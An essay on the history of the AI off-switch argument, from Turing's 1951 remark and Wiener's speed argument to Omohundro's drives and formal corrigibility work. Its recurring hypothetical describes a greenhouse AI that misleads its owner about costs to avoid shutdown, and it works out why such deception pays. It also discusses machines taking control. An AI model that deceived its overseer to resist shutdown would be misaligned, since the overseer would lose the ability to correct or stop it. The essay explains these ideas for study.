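# The AI off-switch argument: its origins from Turing to formal corrigibility

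## What the off-switch argument claims

According to the off-switch argument, a capable artificial intelligence (AI) system, given almost any goal, has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. People who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, often raise the argument when someone suggests that we can always pull the plug on a machine that misbehaves. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) mentioned turning off the power in a BBC radio talk, which survives as *A Transcript of Turing's Lecture*. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) set out the argument in its present form in *The Basic AI Drives*, and since 2015 a small technical literature has tried to describe a machine to which it would not apply.

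The off-switch argument starts from the premise that a machine with a goal does whatever it expects to help with that goal. Once the machine is switched off, it can do nothing more for the goal, so staying on helps with nearly every goal that anyone might give it. A machine that can work this out and can prevent itself from being switched off therefore has a reason to do so. Omohundro (2016) states this argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*.

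Suppose a machine runs a commercial greenhouse. It opens the vents, waters the plants, orders fertiliser and exchanges messages with the staff, and its goal is to have as many kilograms of ripe tomatoes as possible by the end of September. In July the owner, unhappy about the electricity bill, considers turning it off and leaving the plants to a part-time gardener. The greenhouse will produce 900 kilograms this season if the machine keeps running, but only 300 if the gardener takes over. Nobody told the machine to protect itself, but a shutdown in July would reduce the harvest by 600 kilograms, and the machine might prevent one by sending a message that understated the electricity bill.

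### The vocabulary

An *agent*, in this literature, is a system that chooses actions according to what it expects them to bring about. The greenhouse machine is an agent if it compares forecasts of the harvest before it opens a vent. A thermostat that closes a circuit at 18 degrees is not an agent, because it forecasts nothing. The definition doesn't depend on how the system is built. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 presentation, Omohundro (2009) told AI researchers that he did not care whether they built their systems from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because the same pressures applied to all of them.

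A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the greenhouse machine, the number could be the weight of the harvest in kilograms, 900 for one outcome and 300 for another. The term "utility" comes from economics and doesn't imply pleasure or usefulness to people. The units are arbitrary, because grams would describe the same preferences.

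An *expected utility maximiser* is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Suppose the greenhouse machine puts the chance of a July shutdown at one in five. If it does nothing about the owner, its expected utility is 0.8 × 900 + 0.2 × 300 = 780. Suppose that composing the misleading message takes attention away from the plants and costs 10 kilograms, but removes the risk entirely. Then sending it has an expected utility of 890, and the maximiser sends it. In general, where an action removes a probability *p* of shutdown at a cost *c*, and the agent expects utility *V*(on) if it keeps running and *V*(off) if it stops, the action pays whenever

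*p* × (*V*(on) − *V*(off)) > *c*.

Here the left side is 0.2 × 600 = 120 and the right side is 10. If sending the message meant losing more than 120 kilograms, the machine would leave the owner alone. A machine can therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown and still not act on it, because other considerations may outweigh that reason.

Omohundro's argument that a machine would work like this relies on a theorem from the foundations of economics, which he traces to John von Neumann. As he presents it, an agent that does not act as if it maximised some expected utility can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro expects a machine that can rewrite itself to find and remove such weaknesses, but the theorem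 does not establish that prediction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) takes expected utility maximisers as its model but does not try to show that future systems must resemble them.

A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. The greenhouse machine's final goal is tomatoes. Mains electricity is an instrumental goal, because the machine would have no use for it if it had a good enough battery. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the name *instrumental convergence* to the claim that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft that uses decision theory to investigate whether the claim is true, says more plainly that a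 wide range of ends have common means. The off-switch argument is the part of instrumental convergence that deals with one of these means, staying switched on. Someone could accept that part while doubting the rest, such as the claim that nearly all agents would also try to gather resources.

### Four different claims

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a mathematical study of a robot that can disable its own switch, get from Turing to Omohundro to one of their own number, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, within a few paragraphs. It makes a good introduction, but a reader could easily come away thinking that all these people had made the same point. There are at least four points in circulation:

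- People could keep control of a machine by cutting its power.
- People may not know in time that they should.
- The machine may have a reason to stop them.
- Designers can build a machine that has no such reason.

Turing made the power switch prominent in 1951, when he mentioned in passing turning off the power "at strategic moments" as a way people might keep thinking machines subservient. He made the remark in an "even if" clause about what people might be able to do, and did not discuss there how a machine might respond.

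The worry about time comes from Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that when a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." The switch works and nobody is stopping people from using it, but they don't know in time that they should. This can happen even if the machine isn't an agent. A greenhouse pump with a stuck valve can drown the seedlings while everyone who could stop it is asleep.

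In Omohundro's 2008 version of the argument, the machine itself becomes an obstacle to shutdown. His example is a chess-playing robot that tries to stop people from unplugging it. He calls self-protection a *drive*, meaning a tendency that will be present in a goal-seeking system unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Readers on both sides tend to overlook that condition. Omohundro argued that a machine will tend to resist being unplugged if its designers give it a goal and think no further about the matter, not that every possible machine must do so.

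Soares and colleagues made this design problem a research question in 2015. They call a system *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. Their small test case is the *shutdown problem*, which asks how to design a capable agent that stops when its programmers press a shutdown button, and that tries neither to prevent the press nor to cause it. They list five conditions that a solution should meet and report that they know of none that meets them all. The paper that did most to draw attention to the design claim therefore leaves it unproven. Omohundro had proposed something similar in an earlier article on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems. He suggested giving early systems a high value for "gracefully" shutting themselves down in specified circumstances, but he did not write down such a utility function or check what else it would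 lead an agent to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later gave a more hopeful answer, which depends on the machine being uncertain about what people want and on people being reasonably good at choosing it.

Different facts bear on each of these claims, so it matters which one someone is defending. Whether people could cut the power depends on where the machine runs, who can reach the supply, and whether copies exist elsewhere. Whether they would know in time depends on speed and monitoring. Neither question bears on whether the machine has a reason to object to being turned off. If the greenhouse machine couldn't send messages or control its own power supply, it would still do better by its own measure if it kept running, and the owner could still walk over and turn it off. "We can always unplug it" may well be true of that machine even though it has a reason to object, because neither fact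 rules out the other.

In his Scientific American article, Russell quotes Wiener on machines whose operation people cannot efficiently interfere with, then turns directly to a machine with an incentive to disable its off switch. Russell is careful to introduce this as another property. Wiener was writing about speed, but the word "interfere" fits both cases so well that he can seem, in hindsight, to have been writing about machines that resist being switched off.

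### Why the machine needs no fear, consciousness or malice

Most of the resistance to the argument is to the claim that a machine may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Omohundro recalls listeners who stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him. Some objectors told him that he was anthropomorphising, others that his point held only for evolved creatures or only for emotional ones. These complaints are reasonable in one respect. People and animals cling to life because evolution shaped them to, but evolution did not shape a greenhouse controller, so it is not obvious why one would resist being switched off.

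The argument doesn't assume that the machine minds being switched off. The calculation that led the greenhouse machine to send its message includes kilograms of tomatoes and some probabilities, but no term for the machine's own survival. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, the robot can be completely indifferent between life and death, other things being equal, and it must still avoid death if death would keep it from its goal. Telling programmers to leave out any instinct for self-preservation would therefore change nothing.

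Suppose the owner means to replace the machine with a newer model that would bring in 950 kilograms of tomatoes. The old machine's goal is the same as before, but shutdown now gains 50 kilograms, so the machine has a reason to help the owner switch it off. If it had resisted shutdown out of fear of death, the extra tomatoes would not change its mind. Such cases may be rare. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, observes that even a system with many copies of itself will usually try to preserve itself for the sake of its goal, because it can be surer of its own commitment to that goal than of anyone else's.

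The argument doesn't depend on consciousness, for a similar reason. Anyone could do the greenhouse sum with a pencil, and the answer would be the same whether or not the machine was conscious. In a note on the meaning of intelligence, also at Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems using limited resources and sets consciousness aside as fascinating but not part of the discussion. He often adds that the logic applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. Companies are a good example, because a firm can fight a hostile takeover without having any inner life beyond that of its staff. Bacteria are a worse one, because they avoid poison through an instinct built in by natural selection, and the argument has to work without built-in instincts.

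An agent can harm people without malice if its utility function leaves out their interests. Omohundro points out that a simple goal gives no negative weight to harming people, so harming them does not in itself lower the agent's utility. The greenhouse machine's utility function leaves out its owner's wish to save money and her interest in hearing the truth, so the machine treats her as it treats the weather, as something that affects the crop.

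The field's vocabulary has made the argument harder to understand, because readers remember the psychological language instead of the calculation behind the argument. Omohundro compares his robot to a paranoid sociopath. Russell, in Scientific American, writes of a machine's "wish to preserve its own existence", though he adds at once that the trait is neither innate nor something people put there.

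The claim applies only to fairly capable agents. Soares and colleagues grant that it is straightforward to make a simple agent stop at the press of a button. They see a problem only when the agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or manipulating the people who might press it. A controller whose model of the world includes vents and water but not its owner will not mislead the owner. The agent must also have a goal that more running time would serve. Omohundro concedes that the logic fails for some "perverse" goals, most obviously the goal of turning oneself off, but dismisses them as irrelevant to most real systems.

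### The main texts

- 1951: Turing, "Can Digital Computers Think?", BBC radio talk, 15 May.
- 1960: Wiener, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, in *Science*, 6 May.
- 2008: Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives*, in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference, February.
- 2012: Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will*, in *Minds and Machines*, May.
- 2015: Soares and colleagues, *Corrigibility*, at a workshop in Austin, Texas, 25–26 January.
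- 2016: Russell's article in Scientific American.
- 2016: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game*, with a conference version in 2017.

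## Turing's 1951 remark about turning off the power

The BBC broadcast Turing's talk "Can Digital Computers Think?" on 15 May 1951 and repeated it on 3 July. It was the third of five talks on "Automatic Calculating Machines", each about twenty minutes long, by people who had built or worked with Britain's first computers. No recording survives, so Jones worked from the BBC's transcripts in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (2004). According to *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), Turing's mother recalled that she listened to a recording at his house and he refused to join her, though he "plucked up courage" to hear the repeat.

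The BBC broadcast the talks on the Third Programme, an evening service for serious music, literature and ideas. Jones cites an estimate that a single Third Programme broadcast in 1949 drew about 90,000 listeners, when popular programmes on the BBC's other stations reached a few million. An unusually large share of those listeners were academics, artists and intellectuals. The makeup of the audience matters to the dispute over Turing's tone because, on one reading, he was making fun of them.

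Most of the talk defends the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to call digital computers brains. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who opened the series, had told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing agreed that a machine does only what we order it to do, but he saw no need to suppose that we know what our orders will lead to. He mentioned the power switch towards the end, when discussing people who simply dislike the idea of a thinking machine.

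### What "even if" concedes

Turing says that a machine that can think might turn out to be cleverer than its makers, and he asks where that would leave us. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he expects we would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

Turing grants, for the sake of argument, that people could control thinking machines by cutting the power. He neither asserts nor denies it, just as someone who says "even if the train is on time, we'll miss the first act" makes no claim about whether the train will be on time. He claims only that this control would not spare us the humiliation of being outthought, since cutting the power would not make us the better thinkers.

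The plural in "strategic moments" suggests that Turing had in mind occasional interruptions to keep the machines subservient, rather than a single final shutdown of a machine that has gone wrong. Somebody would have to choose the moments, and he doesn't say how they would recognise them. Wiener took up that difficulty in 1960.

Turing also doesn't say in this sentence what the machine would do. He doesn't give it a goal, knowledge of the switch, or anything to lose in a shutdown, such as the greenhouse machine's tomatoes. He comes closest with the word "keep", since if people must keep the machines subservient, the machines presumably might otherwise stop being so. But he gives no reason why they would, and readers who see a machine resisting its off switch here are reading in an idea from later texts.

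### The pig, the rat and the next millennium

Turing then compares this with another threat to our position, the chance that people might one day be "superseded by the pig or the rat". He says that this possibility is hardly controversial in theory, but that we have lived alongside pigs and rats for so long without their getting much cleverer that we no longer worry about it. We feel that it would take several million years if it ever happened, he says, but the new danger is much closer. This explanation makes it difficult to read the line as a joke at the expense of anyone who worries about machines, which is how it sounds when quoted alone, as it often is.

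Turing's comparison with animals shows that nothing in principle guarantees humans their dominant position. We feel safe from other animals because evolution is slow, but that reason doesn't apply to machines, which don't have to wait for evolution. Turing had already used the comparison in a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, where he called the theoretical possibility of our being superseded by another animal species "indisputable".

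Turing said that if machines were going to overtake us at all, it would "almost certainly be within the next millennium", which most naturally means by about 2951. He called the prospect "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it can certainly give us anxiety. The prediction rules out very little, because it is conditional and sets only an outer limit. He was much more definite in the same talk about a narrower achievement. He thought that by the end of the century it would probably be possible to program a machine to answer typed questions so well that an examiner would find it extremely difficult to tell whether a man or a machine was replying.

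*Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an Oxford University Press blog article, uses Turing to argue against present-day alarm about AI. It reports that he called the prospect of machines superseding humans "remote", leaving out the rest of his phrase, "but not astronomically remote". The article also cites his 1952 estimate that it would be at least 100 years before a computer passed his test for thinking. That is much longer than he had allowed in May 1951, which suggests that he was not very sure of any of these dates.

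### "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory"

Turing gave another talk on the subject at about the same time, with a much starker ending. Jack Copeland's editorial introduction to it, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, places it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service programme made in Manchester in which a guest gave a talk and then debated it with a panel. The exact date is uncertain because the Turing Archive's catalogue entry for the typescripts, *AMT/B/4*, gives only "c. 1951", so the two talks do not show a change of mind in either direction.

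In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing describes a machine that learns from a schoolmaster. The machine records what it has done and how each choice turned out, then uses the results from similar situations to guide later choices. To do this it needs some notion of a "favourable outcome", so Turing gives the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time the machine would recognise signs of the schoolmaster's anger as so ominous that he would no longer need the pain key.

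Turing's setup also includes a mechanic. If he suspects that the machine has been operating incorrectly, he may return it to an earlier position and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there. This rollback would erase whatever the machine had learned in the meantime. A machine that chooses actions by their outcomes, tries to avoid the pain key and can be set back at any time has most of what the off-switch argument requires. Turing doesn't ask whether such a machine might learn to behave well only while the mechanic was looking, or try to get hold of the keys. He keeps the mechanic separate from the schoolmaster partly to prevent cheating, since a mechanic who also did the teaching could build the answers in.

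In the last paragraph, Turing assumes for the sake of argument that such machines are possible and considers the consequences of building them. He thinks that once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concludes that at some stage we would have to expect them to take control.

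Turing says the machines would not die as part of his explanation of why they would improve so fast. A human expert takes decades to train and then dies, while a machine keeps what it has learned and can pass it on. Readers who know the modern argument may take him to mean that the machines would refuse to die or would take steps against it, but he doesn't say that. The weak point of his paragraph is the "therefore". Machines could be cleverer than people without being in charge of them, and Turing supports the step from one to the other only with a reference to a novel.

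### Butler's *Erewhon*

The novel is *Erewhon* (1872), by the English writer Samuel Butler. Its narrator finds a remote country whose people have destroyed nearly all their machinery and put the broken remains in a museum. A scholar had persuaded them, in a treatise called "The Book of the Machines", that machines would otherwise supplant the human race. The opponents of machinery won the civil war that followed and abolished everything invented in the previous 271 years. Butler had tried out the idea in an 1863 newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines".

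Butler's scholar first argues that the dullness of present machines is no reason for comfort, because conscious animals developed from creatures no more promising than a mollusc, which has little consciousness. He doesn't fear any existing machine, but he fears how fast machines are developing, since they have changed more in a few centuries than animals have in ages. He answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by comparing people's role in making steam engines to the bumblebee's role in pollinating red clover. The clover cannot reproduce without the bee, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system.

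The argument about control in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* bears on the power switch. The machines become useful rather than rebelling, people build their lives around them, and before long a great many people spend their days stoking and mending them. The book's opponent of machines reckons humanity would be extinct in six weeks if every machine vanished at once, along with all knowledge of how to make more. He therefore wants people to act while they can still bear the loss.

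Butler's argument gives a different reason why an off switch might fail. In Omohundro's argument the machine obstructs the person who reaches for the switch, whereas Butler's person could turn the machines off but would then starve. The owner of the greenhouse would be in this position if she had dismissed the gardener years ago and forgotten how to grow tomatoes. Turing's phrase about machines taking control "in the way that is mentioned" in *Erewhon* appears to refer to this gradual dependence rather than to revolt. This is an inference, because he doesn't say which of the book's arguments he has in mind.

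### Was Turing joking?

Scholars disagree about how seriously to take either passage, and the disagreement is partly about *Erewhon*, because the book is a satire.

Copeland, who edited Turing's papers in *The Essential Turing* (2004), calls the vision at the end of the second talk "now hackneyed", finds more of the same in the first, and adds, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." His view has some merit. The passages are short, come at or near the end of the talks, and don't explain how machines would get from outthinking people to ruling them. In his introduction to the May talk, *Can Digital Computers Think? (1951)*, Copeland says its main aim is to defend the description of computers as brains, and that defence doesn't depend on the remarks about the power switch, the pig and the rat. But Turing may still have made them sincerely, and his step-by-step comparison with animal evolution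 is more careful than a throwaway line needs to be.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot treats the remark as a joke with a serious point. In *Mocking AI Panic*, Proudfoot (2015) describes Turing's response to public fear as "gentle mockery" with "a serious edge", and thinks he almost welcomed the prospect of a humiliating lesson for the human race. Turing had joked about machines in public before. In 1949, after the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could match a mind until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, Turing told *The Times* that a sonnet by a machine "will be better appreciated by another machine". Newspapers of the day also gave him plenty to mock, with talk of "the monster in control" and of people reduced to "degenerate serfs".

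However, some of the mockery in Proudfoot's article comes from how she arranges the quotations. She describes the press protesting at Turing's predictions in *The Times*, then has him reply "drily" with the line about the pig and the rat. But the predictions date from June 1949, and the line comes from a May 1951 talk, where it leads up to a warning that the new danger is closer. Oxford University Press goes further and says that Turing signalled his irony in that passage by citing *Erewhon*, but the citation is in the other talk.

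Even in its proper place, Turing's reference to Butler can't tell us much about Turing's tone, because Butler's own tone is disputed. Proudfoot takes Butler to be ridiculing the opponents of the machine age. Others have read "The Book of the Machines" as a satire of Darwin, though Butler denied in the preface to his second edition that he had meant to laugh at Darwin.

Bernardo Gonçalves reads Turing as writing satire, which he defines as irony with a point, aimed at intellectuals who protect their position by insisting that machines could never do their kind of work. The evidence for this reading goes back to 1947. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society that February, Turing predicted that the "masters" who planned the work of a computer might refuse to let it take over their jobs and might defend themselves with "well chosen gibberish". In 1948 he wrote that intellectual people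 were as unwilling as anyone to admit a rival, and had more to lose. In the second 1951 talk he predicted great opposition from "the intellectuals who were afraid of being put out of a job", and cheerfully told them that they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

Gonçalves's reading also gives a plausible reason for mentioning Butler. After the 1949 interview, a Benedictine monk, Illtyd Trethowan, wrote to *The Times* urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He warned that people might have to guard themselves against hostile machines "like Butler's Erewhonians". When Turing cited the same novel two years later, he may have been ironically accepting his opponents' comparison. The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* describes him as happy to call himself a heretic. He also put "heretical" in his title and mentioned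 Galileo in his closing paragraph, which suggests he knew he would annoy such critics.

This fits the second talk better than the first. In the sentence about turning off the power, Turing says that "we", "as a species", would feel humbled, and he doesn't mention professors. Gonçalves argues that Turing's quarrel was more with chauvinists of various kinds than with humanity as a whole, but the evidence that this sentence is aimed at them has to come from elsewhere.

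Of the three readings, Gonçalves's accounts for the most evidence, and Copeland's is the hardest to reconcile with the fact that Turing made much the same points for four years. But irony does not rule out sincerity, and Turing may have enjoyed alarming his listeners and also believed what he told them. Denis Williams, who knew him at King's College, Cambridge, remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled."

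### How later writers used the remark

Turing's first listeners seem to have paid little attention to his remark about turning off the power. Jones could find only one review of any talk in the series, by Martin Armstrong in *The Listener*. Armstrong takes up Turing's question about where we should be if machines could think, but says he dislikes the idea because it rests on a misuse of words, not because it frightens him. Christopher Strachey, then a schoolmaster at Harrow and later a leading theorist of programming, wrote Turing a four-page letter straight after the broadcast about the likeness between programming a machine to think and teaching.

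The remark had entered the technical literature on AI safety by 2016, when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quoted it near the start of *The Off-Switch Game*. They quote it fairly, keeping the "even if" and continuing to Turing's statement that the danger can give us anxiety, but leaving out the pig and the rat. In the next paragraph, however, they ask how difficult it would be to implement "Turing's idea" of turning off the power, which treats a possibility he had granted in passing as his proposal. They then model when a robot would let a person turn it off.

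Russell, one of the co-authors, completes the change in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that many people who grasp the danger think first of switching the machine off, and gives Turing as an example. His reply is the off-switch argument, which holds that a machine much cleverer than we are will already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. This is a strong answer to someone who proposes the off switch as a remedy, but Turing had mentioned the switch only to say that it would not save our pride.

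Writers who want to reassure people have been no more careful with Turing's sentence. A year before *The Off-Switch Game*, in an article that mentions Russell among those sounding the alarm, Proudfoot wrote that Turing joked that we "might be able to" keep the machines subservient by cutting the power, and credited him with "a good pinch of his usual common sense". This version also drops the "even if", which turns Turing's concession into reassurance. An Oxford University Press article keeps the "even if" but describes Turing as imagining us defending ourselves from "hostile intelligences", although the machines in his sentence have shown no hostility.

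## Wiener and Samuel on whether people could stop a machine in time

Turing did not say how people would know when to turn off a machine's power. Wiener took up that question, without mentioning Turing, in a lecture at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959. *Science* published an adapted version in May 1960 as "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation".

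Wiener argued against a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People who believed this thought they could always interfere with a machine or change what it was doing, so they laughed at Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener accepted that we may never build a machine whose behaviour we could not eventually understand, but he worried that we might understand it only after the machine had finished.

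### The program that beat its programmer

Wiener's main example of a machine surprising its maker was the checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. A simple checkers program scores each legal move by adding up factors such as the pieces it would win and the squares it would command, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and then plays the move with the highest score. Anyone who finds a way to beat it can win the same way every time.

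A learning program also reviews the record of its earlier games, looks for weights that better fit the games it won, and uses them in later games. In his short 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener gives an example in which weights of 10:3:2 for command, mobility and number of pieces might replace 9:4:4. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, Samuel's program could beat him fairly consistently.

In the *Science* article, Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That overstates what happened with Samuel's checkers program. Although Samuel had written its rules, he could not foresee its moves well enough to win. But he could stop it whenever he liked, and he had only a game to lose. Wiener reports in the later book that Samuel was no expert at checkers and went back to winning after more instruction and practice. The program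 is good evidence that a machine can do things its designer did not foresee, but it takes a further argument to show that people might fail to stop one in time.

### The argument from speed

Wiener doesn't number his steps, but they are roughly these:

1. A machine can act faster than people can work out what it is doing.
2. To prevent a disaster, people must find out in time that one is coming, as well as having some way to stop it.
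3. The purpose that people put into a machine may not be quite the one they want.
4. People cannot reverse some of the results.
5. So where people cannot step in before the action is complete, they had better be quite sure that they have given the machine the purpose they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

For the second step, Wiener compares the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient may have nothing wrong with his muscles or motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Likewise, the operator may have a working switch but not know that it is time to use it.

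Wiener gives no formula, but the condition is simple enough to write down. If people take a time *n* to notice that something is wrong and a further time *a* to act, and the damage becomes irreversible at time *h*, the switch helps only when

*n* + *a* < *h*.

Suppose the greenhouse's stuck valve will drown the seedlings in three hours, and closing the stopcock takes ten minutes. A gardener who checks every hour will save them, but one who checks every morning probably won't, even though the stopcock works equally well for both.

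Wiener's examples fail this test in different ways. A driver whose senses and reactions are too slow may hit a wall before he can stop the car. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he doesn't know the spell that stops it. He knows something is wrong, so his trouble is with *a* rather than *n*. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Six months is a long time for a computer, but the owner may still find out too late.

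The third step, about purpose, explains why the machine might be doing harm. Wiener takes it from stories in which magic grants exactly what people ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener thought generals might make the same mistake with a machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. They would have to train it on war games, because nobody has enough experience of nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game left out national survival, the machine might win on points and destroy the country.

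Wiener's conclusion applies only where people cannot step in, and he thinks they should not let a machine run that far ahead of them. In *God and Golem* he says that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He wants a human expert to choose among a translation machine's alternatives as it works, and a doctor to complete any diagnosis that a machine begins. These checks sacrifice some of the speed that made the machine attractive, so people in a hurry will be tempted to drop them.

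He is more doubtful about "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. He says they work against dangers the designer has understood but are of very little value against one that nobody has recognised.

### Not knowing and being obstructed

In 1961, in a chapter added for the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener applied the argument directly to the off switch. He argued that to turn a machine off effectively, we need to know whether the danger point has come, and that having built the machine does not guarantee we will know. He was responding to a claim he had heard "again and again", that learning machines could pose no new danger because we can turn them off when we feel like it.

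Here the operator fails to stop the machine because he lacks information or time, not because the machine resists. The bottle factory would ruin its owner even if it consisted only of moulds and conveyor belts on a timer.

The two problems can look the same from outside. The owner of the greenhouse machine might leave it on because she hasn't opened the electricity bill, or because the machine has sent her a message understating it. In both cases she doesn't know something she ought to know, but in the second the machine has misled her to avoid a shutdown.

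The difference matters most when someone tries to fix the problem. If the owner just hasn't noticed the bill, a monthly reminder solves the problem by shortening *n*. If the machine has a reason to keep her from noticing, it also has a reason to interfere with the reminder, provided it can do so easily enough. The times *n* and *a* then no longer depend only on the equipment and the people, because the machine's choices can lengthen both. Slowing the machine down would help with Wiener's problem but would not remove the machine's reason to mislead the owner.

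### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and "does not possess a will". He says that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in. In his view, any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

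Samuel's claim that machines have no will does not answer Wiener's point about speed. Wiener's argument does not require a machine with a will, and his genie stands for something that carries out a request to the letter. He worries about an obedient machine that does only what its programmer specified, because the programmer may have specified the wrong thing and may not find out in time. In his bottle factory example, the owner goes bankrupt even if the factory has no will.

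Samuel's argument is stronger against the idea that a machine could be original, since his program's winning moves did follow from rules he had written. Wiener answers this in *God and Golem*. He grants that in one sense the designer has built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence, but says the designer need not have foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener says, he would have had no difficulty beating his own program. Both men can be right, since Samuel is talking about where the moves come from and Wiener about whether anybody could have predicted them, but only prediction helps someone decide when to switch the machine off.

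A machine's lack of a will would not answer an argument from instrumental goals either, such as Omohundro's later claim about self-preservation. The greenhouse machine's misleading message follows from its programmer's instruction to maximise the harvest and from its own forecasts. In Samuel's terms, sending the message is a subsidiary intention, derived from the programmer's intention by the programmer's rules. Samuel offered this description as reassurance, but it is very nearly a definition of an instrumental goal.

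Samuel's reply is stronger where he says, roughly, that a machine cannot act until someone has instructed it how to proceed. If this meant instructing it in every step, no machine could find its own way round an off switch. But Samuel gave his own program a general method for choosing moves, and it found the particular moves itself. It chose only among legal moves on a board, so stopping Samuel from unplugging it was never among its options, however well it played. His reassurance was sound for the machines of 1960, but whether it extends to later ones depends on how general their instructions are and how much of the world they can take into account.

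Samuel also claimed that anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Neither argument requires this choice, since a person who believes in free will can still overfill a warehouse with bottles.

Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel commented on a paper Wiener had written before his 1960 article. He called the earlier paper level-headed on the whole, contrasted it with the 1960 article, and regretted Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

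### Good's "docile enough" machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, approached the question of control differently. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and those could presumably design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

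Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article in Gizmodo points out that writers who quote the passage often leave out this condition. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He did not use the condition as a reason to hold back from building one. The paper's abstract is largely about how the brain might store memory and meaning, and control was not the paper's main subject.

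Good's condition assumes that the machine knows how people could control it, is willing to tell them, and tells them the truth. It also assumes that people can understand the advice and carry it out. A machine that is cooperative today might help people guard against its becoming less so later, so relying on its docility to find a method of control is not quite circular. But people would need to know that the machine was cooperative before they could trust its advice, and if they were much less intelligent than the machine, they might be unable to check the advice themselves. The condition also covers only the first machine, while Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on its successors.

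Good's remedy, if it worked, would help with Wiener's problem because the machine could supply the information the operator lacks. It would not help if the machine had a reason to withhold that information. Good allows for that possibility with the word "docile", but he does not explain in that sentence why a machine might not be docile.

### Whether any of them described resistance

Wiener does not claim in his article or book that a machine would resist being stopped so that it could reach its goal. Samuel does not claim this when he denies that a machine has a will, and neither does Good when he states his condition.

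Wiener comes closest to arguing that a machine would resist being stopped in a passage on slavery in his 1960 article. He says that a slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He imagines a clever Greek philosopher dominating the less intelligent Roman who owns him, and thinks that Butler's catastrophe comes nearer as machines improve. The passage is about who ends up in charge, and Wiener doesn't say that the philosopher or the machine would object to being stopped because it had work to finish.

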